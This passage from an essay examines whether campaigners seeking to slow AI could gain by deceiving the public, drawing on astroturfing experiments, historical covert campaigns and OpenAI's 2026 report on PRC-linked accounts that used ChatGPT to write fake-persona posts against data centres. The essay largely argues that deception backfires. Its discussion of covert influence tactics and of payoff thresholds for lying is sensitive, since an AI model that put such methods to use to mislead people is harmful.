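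Readers can come away with a false impression of public opinion without changing their own views. A resident who wrongly believes that her neighbours oppose a data centre may still support it. The false impression matters more when it reaches someone whose job is to respond to public opinion, such as a councillor counting letters of objection. The experiment therefore supports the idea that astroturfing could work on politicians, although it tested ordinary readers of comments.

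### When the sponsor's name comes out

The most detailed experiment on exposure, *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007), used three real front groups, organisations that hide the interests of the companies behind them. The groups' names suggested roughly the opposite of what they wanted. The National Wetlands Coalition opposed federal limits on developing wetlands, Citizens for Better Medicare opposed federal control of prescription prices, and Keep America Beautiful opposed regulation to reduce litter.

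Over four weeks, 204 students at three Midwestern universities completed the study. In the first week they gave their opinions, and the researchers assigned each an issue on which they favoured government action. In the second week, 116 students read a general warning about front groups from "Citizens for Corporate Responsibility", a group the researchers had made up. The other 88 read an unrelated editorial about swearing in politics. In the third week everyone read a press release from a front group. In the fourth they read a news story that exposed the front group's aims and named one of its corporate sponsors (Exxon-Mobil, Merck or Pepsi-Cola).

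The students' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

| Rating | At the start | After the press release | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Front group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Front group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
| Sponsor's reputation | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |

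The front group gained 0.37 points of credibility while its secret held, but after exposure it ended 0.60 points below where it had started. If only credibility mattered, the deception would be worthwhile under the payoff formula only if the risk of exposure were below about 38 per cent. Using the figures for reputation, the threshold is 32 per cent. These percentages shouldn't be applied to a treaty on AI, but they are based on a measured ratio of gain to loss rather than an invented one.

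The sponsors did worse. They gained nothing measurable while they were hidden, since the students didn't know they were involved, and lost about half a point once the news story named them. An organisation that secretly funded a residents' campaign against a data centre would likewise risk its reputation with no chance of improving it.

The results for the issue itself are more encouraging, at least to a deceiver who wants only to weaken support for one law and doesn't care what people think of her afterwards. Support for government action fell by 0.26 points after the press release and recovered most of that after exposure, and Pfau and colleagues conclude that exposure reversed the campaign's effect. But this average combines students who had read the warning with students who hadn't. Among the 88 who hadn't, support fell from 5.51 to 5.13 and recovered only to 5.27, so exposure undid little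 more than a third of the drop. Among the warned students, support fell less and ended slightly above where it began. The groups are small, and chance may explain part of the difference.

She shouldn't take much from the experiment, because it can't show how much the deception added. No group of students read the same arguments under Exxon-Mobil's own name, so the arguments themselves may account for most of the effect. The researchers also picked issues that each student already viewed favourably, and people chosen for high scores tend to score a little lower the next time, whatever they read in between. That tendency can't explain why support rose again after the sponsor was exposed, but it may have exaggerated the initial fall.

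Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates' political attitudes are less stable than other people's, and that handing someone a message makes them pay more attention to it than they would at home. Both problems could inflate the effects of the exposure and the press release.

A later experiment, reported in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017), used a case in which students had been the astroturfers. Before a 2013 Swiss referendum on limiting payments to executives, a job agency working for a public relations firm looked for students to open email accounts under false names and pose online as "critical citizens". Lock and Seele gave business students at a German university either this story or a version rewritten as genuine grassroots lobbying, and analysed 82 valid answers. Those who read about astroturfing trusted the organisation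 less and thought it less authentic. Their first associations included manipulation and deception.

Readers who believed that such lobbying was common also trusted the organisation less. That fits the credibility model, in which suspicion of a whole movement weakens each member's warnings, although distrustful people may just assume that astroturfing happens everywhere. Trust was low even among students who read the grassroots version. The experiment also measured trust only once, after the students read their story, so it compares two kinds of lobbying and can't show how much trust an already trusted organisation would lose.

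Neither experiment involved an advocate who exaggerated a danger she sincerely feared. The public might forgive her more readily than an oil company, because she wasn't lying for money. But an oil company can drop a discredited front group and keep selling oil, whereas an organisation that exists to warn people has little left to offer once they stop believing its warnings.

### Extreme protest and its effect on moderates

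Activists sometimes defend unpopular tactics by saying that such tactics help the cause even if the public hates the people who use them. Two sets of experiments, which share two authors, seem to have produced conflicting evidence on this claim.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the Spanish-language psychology site Psyciencia. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six experiments, participants gave less support to movements that used more extreme tactics. In five, they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause, largely regardless of their earlier views. The researchers suggest that observers thought the actions immoral and felt less emotional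 connection to the movement, and so identified with it less.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) looks instead at how one group's tactics affect another group in the same movement. In two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, participants first read about one organisation, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied. They then all read the same description of a second, moderate organisation.

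In the animal rights experiment, the peaceful version of the first organisation held marches and teach-ins. The radical version blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks, and some of its members advocated violence against farmers. Reading about the radical version raised average support for the moderate organisation from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, where the radicals damaged property and threw stones at oil workers' cars, average support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. They came from the first organisation's tactics. Its aims made no consistent difference, and even a demand to end all fossil fuel use within a year didn't make the moderates look more attractive.

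In the animal rights experiment, the radicals' tactics cut support for their own organisation from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

These results are compatible because they concern different groups. Violence makes the violent group less popular, but it can make a peaceful group with a different name look reasonable by comparison. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found each effect in a separate experiment. In an experiment with 485 people about a British campaign over university catering, radicals raised support for moderates. In one with 455 people about American opponents of fracking, a radical faction lowered support for the radicals instead. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics.

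The findings differ more on support for the cause itself. *The activist's dilemma* reports that extreme protest usually reduced support for the cause, while Simpson and colleagues found no change in support for climate policies or in attitudes to wider animal rights issues. One possible reason is that all of their participants also read about a moderate organisation working for the same cause, which may have limited the damage. That organisation became more popular, but participants were no more willing to back a climate policy or eat less meat. For an advocate who wants a law passed, support for the policy matters more than the organisation's popularity.

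Simpson and colleagues add that their method may have favoured the moderates, because participants read about the two organisations in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast. The bad impression might have spread to the moderates instead if more time had passed between the two readings, or if opponents had persuaded people that the two organisations were one.

None of these experiments tested secret deception, and there is good reason to doubt that it would help moderates the same way. The contrast between radicals and moderates depends on people seeing what the radicals do and knowing that the moderates don't do it. Anyone can see that the people at a teach-in aren't throwing stones. A lie creates no contrast while it stays hidden. Once it comes out, the public can't easily tell which of the liar's colleagues are honest, so the lie is more likely than a blocked road to damage the honest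 ones.

### Honest messages about AI risk

The case for lying also assumes that the truth, as the advocate sees it, won't persuade enough people. One small study from 2026 tested the effect of a sincere argument about AI risk. On 11 March, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as whether systems that learn from human writing might be easier to align with human goals. The audience asked questions at the end.

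Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that nobody did much to restrain the companies. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and a few people moving up one range could raise the median by 20 points. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer.

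People who knew less beforehand changed their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are far too few to show that experts find the argument weak, but an advocate who argues openly can at least notice this pattern and ask the experts what they thought was wrong with her case.

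The study has serious limits as evidence that honesty works. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting average of 50.5 per cent was far above the 16.2 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question that did not assume unrestrained companies. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker helped to write it. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the matched results. People who had just heard the speaker may have felt they ought to sound more worried, even in an anonymous survey. The study measured opinions the same evening, so the change may not have lasted.

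The payoff model depends on how much a lie adds to the best honest campaign. None of these experiments measured that, for AI or any other subject. A better test would randomly assign people to receive an honest warning, an exaggerated one or neither, and later reveal the exaggeration to some of them.

Polls give another reason to doubt that advocates need to deceive the public. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), most Americans in surveys already favour regulating AI, and concern about its risks seems to have grown. In a July 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreeing with a survey statement is easy, and many of those voters would probably rank AI well below their rent or their health. Even so, if bills fail while most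 voters say they support regulation, the obstacle is probably how little voters care about it or how hard the industry lobbies. A frightening falsehood would help only if it changed one of those.

### Years, legislators and opponents

The experiment by Pfau and colleagues lasted a month, which is too short to measure harm to a reputation that takes years to build. It recorded what students thought immediately after they read the exposing article, when they were probably angriest. Their disapproval might have faded by the summer, or it might have settled into a general belief about everyone on that side of the issue. Real scandals can do lasting harm of that kind. For example, researchers measured a fall in vaccination after a covert operation used a vaccination drive as cover.

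Students and online volunteers are also poor substitutes for legislators. A student reads one press release from a group she will never meet, while a committee member may question the same expert every year, has staff who can check the expert's claims, and has rivals who would like to show that he was fooled. This probably makes a lie harder to sustain and more damaging to the liar when it fails. But legislators are busy, and one who wants an excuse to vote for a bill may not look closely at the evidence. Researchers know little about how policymakers think about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* identifies only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on it, a survey of 690 local officials that concentrated on uses such as self-driving vehicles and automated surgery.

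Researchers control when participants in an experiment learn the truth, but a real campaign has opponents who can warn the public before a deception begins. Psychologists call this inoculation, because it exposes people to a weakened form of a misleading argument so that they will resist the full version. *Protecting Against Disinformation* (Boman, 2023) reported an online experiment with 534 people, in which inoculating them against an astroturf attack worked better than saying nothing about it.

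Evidence is mixed on how well such warnings protect people. Pfau and colleagues' warning named no particular front group but still modestly helped students keep their original views. Zerback and Töpfl tested three kinds of inoculation against forged comments. Only the one that rebutted the arguments the comments later made had any effect, and that effect soon wore off. An AI company would therefore do best to rebut a particular falsehood, and it could repeat the rebuttal as often as it liked. If it caught one advocate lying, it could also use her case to warn legislators about every other expert who asked them to slow AI down.

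## Six historical campaigns that used deception or threats

The experiments tested deceptions that lasted a few weeks and changed nothing outside the study. Historical campaigns had years to succeed or go wrong, and some had lives at stake. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the deception, so claims about what it achieved rest mostly on timing, documents and historians' judgement.

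### British propaganda in the United States, 1940 to 1941

In May 1940, as German troops overran France and the Low Countries, only 7 per cent of Americans thought their country should declare war on Germany, according to a Gallup poll cited by History News Network. Britain badly needed that to change, and Winston Churchill approved a new office in New York, British Security Coordination, under the Canadian war hero William Stephenson. Its official job was to prevent German sabotage in American ports, but according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Origin of the US-UK Intelligence Special Relationship* (2026), its real tasks included promoting British policy, curbing fascist movements and spreading propaganda.

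This campaign is a good candidate for a justified covert campaign, because the enemy was Nazi Germany and Walzer used Britain's position early in the war as an example of a supreme emergency.

The historian Justus Doenecke describes some of the office's work in an Independent Institute review of Thomas Mahl's book *Desperate Deception*. The British forged a "secret German map" showing designs on South America, which President Roosevelt cited in a speech in October 1941. One of their operatives arranged slanted polls at the conventions of a veterans' organisation and a trade union federation. They also worked with American groups that favoured intervention, and helped to lead a federal investigation of Hamilton Fish, the congressman who led the House opponents of intervention. Much of this misled American voters. Defence of others is a weak excuse for deceiving them, because they weren't threatening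 Britain and their sons would have to fight if the campaign succeeded.

The United States entered the war only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on it, so evidence of the campaign's effect has to come from earlier public opinion and the aid that America sent Britain in 1940 and 1941. Henry Hemming, in a book reviewed in the CIA's *Intel Officer Bookshelf* (2019), uses opinion polls from the time to argue that the campaign worked. The Cipher Brief's *What History Teaches Us About Agents of Influence* objects that the effect of such operations is extremely hard to measure. Americans were also hearing about the bombing of London and German submarines in the Atlantic then, and according to HistoryNet, such events mattered more than anything the British said.

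Doenecke thinks Mahl was wrong to assume that Britain played the crucial role, because many Americans favoured intervention for their own reasons. He notes that Senator Arthur Vandenberg voted against Roosevelt's proposals throughout 1941, so if British agents seduced him to change his mind, as Mahl suggests, they had limited success. Cull (1995), in *Selling War*, gives British propaganda more credit, concluding that it brought America to the brink of war but left Japan and Hitler "to finish the job".

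Britain was also slow to use an honest alternative, which was to let American reporters cover the bombing. According to the Kirkus review of Cull's book, British officials obstructed these reporters, although their coverage did a great deal to turn American opinion. The reviewer suspects that letting Americans see what was happening achieved more than skilful propaganda did. If so, Britain had a less harmful option, and some of the deception wasn't necessary even in a supreme emergency.

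The truth came out slowly, long after the war, when exposure could do Britain little harm. A former agent published an admiring biography of Stephenson in 1962, and the office's official history, which Roald Dahl helped write, was secret until 1999, according to WGBH's *How Britain tried to influence the US election in 1940* (2017).

An earlier British campaign had done Britain more harm. In a review of Cull's book for the Independent Institute, Doenecke notes that some extreme opponents of intervention believed British propaganda had lured America into the First World War. Britain had a much better cause in 1940, but it had to be subtle, partly because heavy-handed propaganda would have confirmed these opponents' suspicions.

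### Soviet support for the campaign against the neutron bomb

The Soviet campaign of 1977 and 1978 more closely resembles an attempt to slow AI, because it aimed to stop a new technology. *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (Viola, 2015) describes neutron bombs as small thermonuclear weapons with less blast and more radiation than usual. The United States planned them to defend Western Europe. American newspapers started the controversy in 1977 by describing a weapon that would kill people and leave buildings standing.

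The Soviet Union didn't have to invent that description. It openly denounced the bomb and secretly supported protests in Western Europe through communist parties and front groups. In the Netherlands, the Communist Party led a campaign that spread well beyond the left with the help of religious peace groups. Most marchers had their own reasons for opposing the bomb and would not have known about the Soviet role.

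InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* quotes William Casey, then CIA director, telling guests at a 1984 Halloween party that the Soviets had spent about $100 million on the campaign. This is an unaudited estimate from a rival spy chief.

In April 1978 President Carter deferred production of the bomb but didn't cancel it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*. He had hesitated for almost a year, under pressure from protesters, the press and allied governments, so it's hard to tell how much the hidden Soviet support contributed. President Reagan reopened the question in 1981.

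The victory may have backfired. An ADST oral history by American diplomats reports that the neutron bomb fiasco made the Carter administration more determined to put longer-range missiles in Europe. According to the Wilson Center, NATO agreed in 1979 to deploy 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles starting in 1983. NATO's stated reason was to balance Soviet nuclear forces, so the dispute over the neutron bomb was at most a contributing cause. But the planned 572 missiles were still a setback for any Soviet official who had hoped the campaign would keep new American weapons out of Europe.

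Peace activists suffered a different harm. When a much bigger movement formed to oppose those missiles, its critics could cite real Soviet operations as a reason to distrust it. In *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, an article in the American magazine Reader's Digest, Barron claimed that the Kremlin had exploited "mankind's longing for peace" through secrecy, forgery and fear. A sincere protester could show that nobody had paid her, but she couldn't show the same for the organisers of a march she had joined. Opponents of data centres now face similar accusations of foreign influence.

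The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* argues that the peace movements influenced the end of the Cold War more than most histories admit. The magazine sympathises with the movements, and historians disagree about the claim. If the claim is right, the movements were strong enough without a secret sponsor, whose help mostly gave their opponents something to use against them.

### The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan

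In 2010 the CIA began to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted proof before sending troops into an allied country, so it tried to get DNA from children in the compound under cover of a vaccination drive. Shakil Afridi, a Pakistani doctor working for the CIA, hired health workers who didn't know the drive's real purpose. It is still unclear whether they got any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May 2011, and in July the Guardian revealed the ruse.

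The Pakistani Taliban had claimed for years that vaccination was a Western plot, and now they could point to a real one. They intensified their propaganda, accusing health workers of spying and claiming that the polio vaccine was meant to sterilise Muslims.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measured what happened to children's vaccination rates. It compared districts where the propaganda was likely to be persuasive with districts where it wasn't, because a change in the economy or the health service might also have affected rates after July 2011. To estimate how persuasive the propaganda would be in each district, it used the share of the vote that a coalition of Islamist parties won there in the 2008 election, three years before the scandal.

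Comparing districts with few and many Islamist voters helps to isolate the cause. Suppose vaccination falls from 50 to 48 per cent in districts with few such voters and from 50 to 40 per cent in districts with many. Something that affected the whole country could explain a two-point fall in both, but not the further eight-point fall in the districts with many. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and it works only if vaccination would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of district without the scandal.

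The second comparison was between children of different ages. Most children who received the polio vaccine had their first dose within three months of birth. Parents of children born before March 2011 had therefore mostly made their decision before the news broke, while parents of children born from July onwards made it afterwards. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

vaccinated = β × (born after the news × Islamist support) + district effect + birth-month effect + other controls + error

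The district effect removes lasting differences between districts, and the birth-month effect removes nationwide changes. β is then the extra change in vaccination where Islamist support was higher.

For each standard deviation increase in Islamist support, the rate of first polio doses fell by a further 5.8 percentage points, against a sample average of 42 per cent. The rates for measles vaccination and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus each fell by 5.4 points. Vaccination rates fell by between 23 and 39 per cent in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to those at the 10th.

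Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked several other explanations. Vaccination rates had not been falling faster in the Islamist districts before the scandal. Vaccination drives didn't become rarer there afterwards, which suggests that parents were refusing vaccines rather than failing to get them. Militants began attacking health workers in July 2012, eventually killing 70, but the main sample includes only children born by then. Girls' rates for the polio and combined vaccines fell by about three points more than boys', which fits the rumour that the vaccine would sterilise girls in particular.

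The method can't show how far vaccination fell across Pakistan, because the birth-month effect removes any decline shared by the whole country, such as one caused by parents everywhere becoming slightly more suspicious. The study also can't fully separate the effect of the CIA's ruse from that of the Taliban's propaganda. Vaccination fell more in places where people didn't get their news from the mainstream media, even though those media had reported the ruse widely. That suggests the propaganda did much of the harm. The CIA hadn't planned for its ruse to support that propaganda, but anyone who deceives the public while an enemy is looking for propaganda material risks supplying it.

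The researchers also found about 0.83 more polio cases per district each year for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, compared with an average of 0.89 cases. This estimate is less certain than the one for vaccination because it relies on small counts from only four years. Vaccination partly recovered among children born after mid-2012, perhaps because health workers had begun enlisting religious leaders who endorsed vaccines. A Pakistani court sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison.

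In January 2013, the deans of 12 American schools of public health protested to President Obama about the CIA's use of vaccination programmes for intelligence work. The White House replied in May 2014 that the CIA had stopped the practice in August 2013, according to Summers and Morrison's *Fake CIA Vaccine Campaign*.

The ruse stayed secret for as long as the CIA needed, but its exposure still harmed Pakistani children. An advocate who planned to keep a lie hidden only until a vote would also have to count the harm that exposure could cause afterward.

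### Threats against an animal-testing company

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, or SHAC, wanted to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and household products on animals. Its founders began the campaign after covert footage from inside the company became public in 1997. Some members later threatened firms that did business with the company. The Independent's *Animal rights activists jailed for blackmail* describes a conspiracy from 2001 to 2007 against suppliers and other firms with only secondary links to the laboratory. The International Business Times UK reports that two later defendants took part in a campaign that included false accusations of paedophilia.

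SHAC's choice of targets makes its threats hard to defend even for someone who thinks animal testing is a serious wrong. A supplier's employee is much less responsible for the tests than the people who order them, and the employee's family isn't responsible at all.

The pressure did have an effect, as the company moved to the United States after years of attacks that included fire-bombing vehicles (Southern Poverty Law Center, *British Arrest Animal Rights Activists*). But SHAC never achieved its aim, and the laboratory near Cambridge was still working when a British court jailed seven activists for four to 11 years in 2009. Five more received sentences of 15 months to six years in a later case (Channel 4 News, *Animal rights activists jailed*). A US court had already convicted six activists and SHAC's American organisation over their use of a website to incite harassment. The activists'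 sentences ranged from one to six years (Southern Poverty Law Center, *Animal Rights Activists Get Prison in Web Threat Case*), and the judge ordered three of them to help pay more than $1 million in restitution (Agres, *Animal activists sentenced*).

Threats are harder to keep secret than covert sponsorship because everyone who receives a threat is a potential witness. As SHAC's campaign continued and reached more firms, the police could collect more evidence.

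The consequences also reached other campaigners. Corporate Watch, which sympathises with the activists, says that section 145 of Britain's Serious Organised Crime and Police Act was written to stop campaigns like SHAC's against a company's customers, suppliers and investors. It also accuses the police of trying to extend blackmail law to direct action more generally. Animal Aid's *Justice or repression?* (2009) objected that the trial of SHAC members highlighted hoax bombs and other acts that nobody had proved were linked to the defendants. Even if these complaints are fair, this is a predictable danger of running a public campaign alongside anonymous threats, because outsiders can't easily tell who did what and may suspect people who only held placards.

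A campaign that put the same kind of pressure on an AI company would face much stronger opponents than SHAC did, and SHAC failed to close one contract laboratory. The suppliers and investors of the leading AI developers include some of the richest companies in the world, which could afford far more security and legal help.

### Peter Gleick and the Heartland Institute

Peter Gleick's deception in 2012 is easier to defend than most of these cases because it produced true information. Gleick was a respected water and climate scientist who led the Pacific Institute, a research organisation in California. He pretended to be someone else to obtain internal documents from the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed action on climate change and questioned how serious the problem was. He then sent them anonymously to journalists. The documents included plans for a school curriculum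 that would teach children arguments against climate change, according to PBS's *Climate Expert Assumed False Identity to Obtain Documents*.

He confessed about a week later. Scientific American's *Scientist Says He Lied to Obtain Documents from Climate Skeptic Group* quotes him calling the deception "a serious lapse of my own professional ethics and judgment". The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Peter Gleick admits he lied to get climate documents* (2012) reports that he apologized and said his frustration with anonymous efforts to attack climate science had clouded his judgment. This is an unusually frank example of the self-deception Yudkowsky warned about, and it came from a man who knew his field well and had a reputation to lose.

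Gleick deceived only Heartland, and the public learned more about an organisation that was trying to influence them. The case for what he did would be fairly strong if none of the documents had been disputed, but Heartland called one of them, a strategy memo, a fake and accused him of forging it. According to Hunt (2012), in *Peter Gleick reveals himself as source of Heartland documents*, Gleick said that someone had sent him the memo anonymously and that he lied to Heartland afterwards to find out more.

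The truth about the memo is still disputed. *Pacific Institute Reinstates Peter Gleick Following Heartland Exposé* (Goldenberg, 2012) reported that the institute said it had found no evidence for the accusation but published no details of its investigation. Gleick may well have been telling the truth, but he had just admitted to lying about the same affair, so people had less reason to believe him. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group on Heartland's side, could then dismiss the memo as a clumsy forgery and say it was the only document that looked damaging.

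The Pacific Institute reinstated Gleick as president that June. Its board accepted his apology, while Heartland, which called the affair "Fakegate", kept pressing its accusation, according to KQED's *The Heartland Institute cries foul as Gleick is invited back to work*.

Climate science was well protected from the scandal because its evidence comes from thousands of researchers and from measurements that anyone can check, none of which depended on Gleick's honesty. Warnings about AI systems that don't exist yet are more vulnerable to this kind of damage because they rely more on expert judgement.

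### Greenpeace and the Brent Spar

Greenpeace made a false claim in 1995 but probably didn't lie. Shell wanted to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy, in deep water northwest of Scotland. Activists boarded it on 30 April, arguing that dumping it would harm sea life and that nobody should use the ocean as a rubbish dump. Drivers boycotted Shell's petrol stations, especially in Germany, where Chancellor Helmut Kohl also opposed the plan (Deutsche Welle, *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On*, 2005). Shell gave in on 20 June.

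On 16 June, four days before Shell gave in, Greenpeace claimed that the buoy still held more than 5,500 tonnes of oil. Shell had estimated 53 tonnes of oil and oily wax. An independent survey by Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, later found between 74 and 103 tonnes, according to The Independent. Shell had underestimated the amount by as much as half, and Greenpeace's figure was at least 50 times too high.

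Greenpeace admitted the mistake in September. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Greenpeace's sampling equipment had become stuck in a pipe and never reached the storage tank. Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, wrote to Shell: "That was wrong, and I apologize". Nobody has shown that Greenpeace knew the figure was false when it published it, so this isn't a case of disinformation. The case shows what may happen when the public learns, after a campaign has won, that one of its claims was badly wrong.

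Shell kept to its decision after the apology. In 1995, the commission that oversees the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic called for a moratorium on dumping old offshore installations, according to Hacke (2023), and a ban followed in 1998. The false figure can't account for most of the campaign's success, because Greenpeace announced it several weeks after the occupation began. The main argument against using the sea as a dump also applied whether the buoy held 50 tonnes of oil or 5,000.

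Scientists disagreed about that argument. Rice (1996), in *The beached buoy*, thought Shell had been right to want to sink the buoy, though for the wrong reasons. But people could still accept the argument after they stopped believing the number.

Greenpeace suffered more than its cause did. Hacke says that it lost the trust of supporters and the media, particularly in Britain, and quotes the political scientist Grant Jordan's view that it damaged its own image more than Shell's. This damage came from an error that Greenpeace itself corrected within three months. A deliberate lie that someone else exposed would probably have hurt it more.

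### Who paid, and when secrecy mattered

| Campaign | Was the aim reached? | When the truth came out | Who else bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| British propaganda | Yes, but largely through other events | In stages from 1962 | American voters and opponents of intervention |
| Soviet support for protests | Partly, since Carter deferred the bomb | Western intelligence was studying it by 1977 | Sincere peace activists |
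| CIA vaccination ruse | Bin Laden was killed, but the ruse's contribution is unclear | Two months after the raid | Pakistani children and health workers |
| SHAC's threats | No | Targets knew of the threats at once | Staff of other firms, and peaceful campaigners |
| Gleick's false identity | Yes, journalists got the documents | About a week after the leak | The Pacific Institute |
| Greenpeace's wrong figure | Yes | Within three months | Shell, briefly |

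The three governments' deceptions mostly harmed other people rather than the governments themselves. A state can survive a scandal that would ruin a campaign group, and the people it harms may live in another country and have no vote in its elections. Gleick and Greenpeace suffered more of the consequences themselves, partly because they admitted what they had done. A small organisation that warns about AI would probably be unable to escape blame for deception either, and its deception could also harm honest people in the same movement, as Soviet support harmed peace activists.

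Secrecy mattered most when the result depended on people continuing to believe something. Exposing a forged map could not undo America's entry into the war once its troops were fighting Germany, and the Guardian's report could not undo the raid that killed bin Laden. Vaccination, however, depended on parents' continued trust, because they had to decide again with each child. A treaty to slow AI would be more like vaccination, since governments could withdraw from it later.

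A wrong figure can also do little lasting harm if the decision doesn't rest on it, as with the Brent Spar. But that gives an advocate little encouragement to lie, because if her case would survive exposure of the lie, she could probably have made it without lying, and if it wouldn't, she is relying on the lie staying hidden.

Exposed deceptions did the most damage to a wider cause when an opponent was ready to exploit them. The Taliban already told people to distrust vaccines, and supporters of new missiles already suspected the peace movement. The AI industry would be just as ready to exploit a deception by people trying to slow AI development.

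### The deceptions that nobody discovered

These six cases can't show how often deception works, because we know only about the deceptions that somebody discovered or admitted. O'Sullivan, reviewing a book about Nazi spies, points out that successful espionage is supposed to stay secret, which leaves historians with little to study. Similarly, if a group secretly paid for a local campaign 30 years ago, won and never told anyone, it would look today like a group of concerned residents.

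Suppose people carried out 100 political deceptions, and 50 achieved their aims. If outsiders discover half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, the record will contain 25 failures and five successes. A historian who counted them would conclude that deception works one time in six, when it works half the time.

The bias could instead make deception look more effective than it is. Many schemes probably fail before anyone notices them, while a deception that changes a law attracts journalists and investigators. If outsiders discovered half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, the same historian would conclude that deception works five times in six. Historians can't correct for this bias because nobody knows the two rates of discovery.

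Reviewers in an H-Diplo discussion raise the same difficulty about a history of British covert action. One asks how its author can generalize from the operations that happen to be known. Another asks how anyone can know that Britain was more restrained than the United States, since secret services try to hide their excesses. According to Cull, the British government seems to have tried to destroy the evidence of its propaganda in America.

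People also tend to flatter themselves in the records that survive. Stephenson commissioned his office's official history so that its achievements wouldn't be forgotten, and his former agents wrote it. His best-known biography, *A Man Called Intrepid*, was so inaccurate that its American publisher later reissued it as fiction, according to Hemming. Intelligence agencies can also have a reason to exaggerate an enemy's success, since a formidable enemy justifies a larger budget. Casey may have exaggerated for this reason at his party. An advocate who read only such accounts would greatly overestimate the power of covert influence.

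She might instead argue that the record is biased against her plan because the best deceptions stay secret. She could be right, but undiscovered successes give her no evidence that her own plan would be one of them. They also don't cancel the harm done by the deceptions that were exposed. The estimated fall in vaccination in Pakistan would be just as large if the CIA had run many other ruses that stayed secret.

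A fair test would need a list of comparable honest and deceptive campaigns, compiled before anyone knew their outcomes. No such list exists, and it would be hard to make one because people planning a deception are unlikely to disclose it.

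## Covert and open efforts to influence AI policy in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably in China. One group had posed as ordinary Americans to criticise the data centres that companies need to train and run AI systems. There is no sign that these people feared human extinction, but their campaign is the closest recent test of what covert influence might achieve for an advocate of slowing AI, because they tried to turn the public against part of the AI industry.

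### Real news from invented Americans

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for short English comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for rising household bills. X accounts that were most likely fake then posted the results with links to genuine news stories about electricity prices.

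Some of the accounts that X later made public had names like Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson, according to Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm*. They shared articles from The Southern Maryland Chronicle and spread the news that PJM Interconnection, a regional grid operator, had raised its prices by 76 per cent.

Most of this was covert influence rather than disinformation. The links led to real journalism, but nothing in it would have shown readers that Thomas Jackson didn't exist. One comic strip may have been disinformation. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), an analysis by a company that tracks online threats, describes it as designed to look as if a Maryland news outlet had published it, but OpenAI mentions only comic strips based on a regional paper's reporting.

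The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments accusing the United States of seeking technological dominance. Its members told ChatGPT to draw President Trump and leave out the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked them to other accounts on X whose supposed owners complained that ChatGPT had exposed their personal data. The company says those claims were entirely false. It has an interest in denying them, but if it is right, this part of the campaign was disinformation.

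Neither group reached many people. OpenAI found no evidence that the data centre posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own accounts. It rated the second group Category One on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far influence operations spread. That rating means the activity stayed on one platform and did not reach beyond its original audience. Because so few people saw either the true stories posted under false names or the outright falsehoods, their failure doesn't show which would have been more persuasive.

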